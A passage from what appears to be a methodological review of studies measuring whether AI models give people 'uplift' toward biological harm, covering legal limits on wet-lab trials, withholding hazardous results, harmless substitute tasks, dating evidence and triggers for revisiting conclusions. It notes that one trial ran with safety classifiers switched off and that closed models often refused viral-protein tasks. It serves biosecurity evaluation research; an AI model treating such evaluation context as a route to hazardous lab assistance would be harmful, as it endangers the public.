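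Some interviewees' suggestions could help with the missing studies. Companies often launch products in stages, and researchers could compare people who get access early with those who get it later. If a research institute introduced an AI system one laboratory at a time, the comparison could provide evidence about trained people doing legitimate wet-lab work. That evidence would be weaker if staff in the laboratories still waiting for access used another chatbot.

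### Legal, ethical and security limits

According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no overarching biosafety law with enforceable penalties beyond its programme for certain dangerous agents and toxins. A White House policy from July 2026 covers plans to create or modify an agent that meets its definition of dangerous gain of function, including plans from computer-based research. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a country of concern. Researchers can therefore study AI design on a computer more freely than they can test a dangerous design in a laboratory.

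A second policy, issued on 5 November 2026, requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must check both customers and sequences. A federally funded end-to-end trial would have to follow this rule, so its organisers could not let participants order from whichever company they chose.

Trials also teach participants some of the skills they measure. Active Site obtained approval from an ethics board and a biosafety committee, used low-risk materials, and had safety officers supervise participants. These precautions make a trial safer but less like a secret project. Gupta and colleagues point out that nobody may carry out the attack plans that participants write, a limit that no precaution can remove.

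Publishing the results of an uplift study can create an information hazard, meaning that the information could help someone cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum said that biosafety and national security experts would review the results of its wet-lab study and decide whether and when to release them. This precaution is sensible, but it could bias the public evidence. Suppose four of ten trials find large uplift and reviewers withhold two of those four. Readers would see large uplift in two of eight trials, or 25 per cent, when the true share was 40 per cent.

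The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed did not expect to publish three of their 16 studies, for security or commercial reasons. Trial teams could reduce the resulting bias in reviews by registering every trial publicly and announcing when it ends. An independent board could then state whether the uplift was small, large or uncertain without releasing the details.

### What harmless substitutes can show

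Because of these limits, wet-lab trials use harmless tasks that require some of the same skills. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a small pilot in which novices tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Hong and colleagues used a virus that cannot replicate by itself and is common in gene therapy. Active Site says this virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza.

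Novices who fail at an easier substitute task would probably also fail at the harder one under similar conditions. Success is less informative, because the harder task may include obstacles that the substitute lacks. Relative uplift may also differ between the two tasks. AI may add little for a common laboratory virus, because information about it is easy to find online. For a less familiar virus, AI might add more because online help is scarce, or less because the model also has little information about it.

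Lee and colleagues tested both a harmless protein and a viral protein, so their results offer a limited check on whether harmless substitutes are adequate. The agents' reliability depended on the protein, and closed models often refused tasks that involved viral proteins. A test with only the harmless protein could therefore overstate how much help a user of a safeguarded model would get. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that, before a trial starts, organisers should ask specialists and decision-makers how good the substitute is. It would then be harder for them to dismiss the task if they disliked the result.

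### Recording the date of the evidence

A reviewer should record when researchers collected their data as well as when they published, because the same study can appear under several dates. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a RAND-led study, draws on interviews from July and August 2025. Gupta and colleagues cite it as a 2025 paper, RAND's page dates it March 2026, and the team revised a preprint under another title in May 2026.

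For an uplift trial, the record also needs the models, safeguards and users. An entry for Hong and colleagues' trial could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data collected | 26 June to 22 August 2025 |
| Published | 18 February 2026 |
| Main models at the start | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini |
| Added during the trial | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Safeguards | Safety classifiers switched off |
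| Users | Novices with four hours of AI training |
| Released before publication | Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others |
| Released since publication | GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, among others |

The data were already 180 days old at publication. A review published in November 2026 would rely on evidence about 15 months old, though the paper came out only nine months earlier. The reviewer could still write that mid-2025 models did not significantly increase novices' completion of the core tasks, but without "mid-2025", readers would take this as a claim about current models.

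### Setting triggers and publishing updates

A reviewer can decide in advance what would be reason to revisit each conclusion, an approach similar to the National Academies' "if-then" strategy for government assessments. The reviewer then doesn't have to rewrite the whole review whenever a developer releases a model.

| Trigger | Conclusion to reopen |
|---|---|
| A wet-lab trial finds that AI raises novices' completion rate by at least 10 percentage points | AI gives novices little help with complete laboratory tasks |
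| Researchers publish a wet-lab trial of trained people | It is unclear whether experts or novices will become dangerous first |
| A developer declares a threshold crossed or changes its wording | The developer's models remain below the threshold |
| Investigators find that AI made a difference in a real attempt | There is no direct evidence of harm |
| A government changes DNA screening or laboratory rules | Physical and legal barriers remain as described |
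| Six months pass | The search and list of models are current |

The 10-point trigger matches the gain that Righetti used in his model of bioterrorism risk. Another reviewer might choose a different number, but should choose it before seeing the result. Parry and colleagues similarly asked forecasters how a hypothetical trial result would change their estimates. A high benchmark score alone should prompt only a dated note, unless the reviewer has already explained why that score would change the conclusion.

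An update can be short. The *International AI Safety Report* published an interim update between its two full editions, and the Congressional Research Service revised its briefing 11 days after the November 2026 DNA screening policy. A good update lists the new evidence, the conclusions that changed and those that did not. It should also explain any deletions and link to the previous version, so that readers can tell whether the reviewers changed their minds or only shortened the text.

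### Which findings age fastest

Model scores go out of date quickly, as the rapid rise in scores on the Virology Capabilities Test shows. Findings about refusals can go out of date even sooner, because a developer can change a model's safeguards without releasing a new model.

Uplift estimates also age quickly, because both the models and their users improve. An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that the same group of people might perform differently only six months later because they had become more familiar with AI. Gradual change can also hide a large total effect. If each of four new models makes users 1.2 times as successful as the previous one did, no single step looks dramatic, but together they more than double the success rate:

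1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1

To catch this, trials need a comparison group without AI as well as one using the previous model.

Findings about physical barriers usually go out of date more slowly, because people still have to obtain equipment, handle materials and notice when an experiment has failed. The completion rate without AI in Hong and colleagues' trial should therefore stay useful for longer than the rate with AI, if later trials use similar people, tasks and laboratories. Automated laboratories could weaken these barriers and new screening rules could strengthen them, so a reviewer should still date each claim.

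Lessons about study methods stay useful longest. Carry-over will bias a crossover trial whichever model people use, and a trial with few successes will always give an imprecise ratio. A reviewer can keep an old trial as a guide to design long after its models have gone out of use, and reuse its tasks to measure what has changed.
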